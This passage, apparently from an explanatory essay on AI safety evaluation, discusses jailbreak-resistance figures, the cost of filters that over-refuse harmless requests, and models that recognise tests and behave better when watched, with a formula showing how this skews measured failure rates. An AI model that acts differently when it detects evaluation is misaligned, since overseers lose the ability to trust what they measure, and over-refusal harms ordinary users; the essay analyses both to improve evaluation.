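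These figures are good evidence that some safeguards became much harder to defeat, but they don't establish that outside testers were the cause. Companies built new filters in the same period, and would presumably have built some of them without outside testing. The gap between biology and other topics doesn't show the cause either, because companies and outside testers both concentrated on biology.

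The figures also don't show that overall risk fell. Stronger protection against bioweapons misuse doesn't stop a fraudster who needs only 10 minutes to get past a model's safeguards. Attackers who get past them can also now use more capable models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

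A company can also make its safeguards harder to defeat by refusing more requests of every kind. Suppose 10 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter stops all 10 but also wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. It would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests, many from students and nurses with ordinary questions about disease. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers through a bounty and a public test in 2025. A low number of successful attacks in any such contest is impressive only if the filter also refuses few harmless requests.

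### When the model recognises the test

All these measurements rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is becoming less safe, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Suppose a model breaks its rules 10% of the time when it treats a situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 8%. If its successor behaves identically in real use but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 2%. The company could truthfully report that failures had fallen by three quarters, although users would be no safer. In general,

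measured rate = (1 − *r*) × rate when the model treats the test as real + *r* × rate when it recognises the test

where *r* is the share of tests it recognises. Evaluators know only the measured rate. They can estimate *r* by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and it may also mistake real use for a test.

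A model that recognises a test can also appear more dangerous than it is, as Astra would have if it attacked AISI's simulated targets only because it knew they weren't real. Correcting for recognition therefore requires knowing how it changes the model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens.

This problem only partly affects jailbreak tests. If an expert gets accurate instructions for a weapon out of a model, the instructions would work whether or not the model thought it was being tested. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, since the model may have refused only because it recognised the tester. This could explain some of the extra hours that AISI's experts needed, although a separate filter that only scores text is less able to behave differently in a test.

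The researchers in Gujarat had a similar problem. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the day and switch them off afterwards. The engineers who did the backchecks came unannounced. The nearest equivalent for AI is checking a random sample of what a model does in real use, or replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did before it released Astra. That works for ordinary misbehaviour but much less well for jailbreaks, because few real users are skilled attackers.
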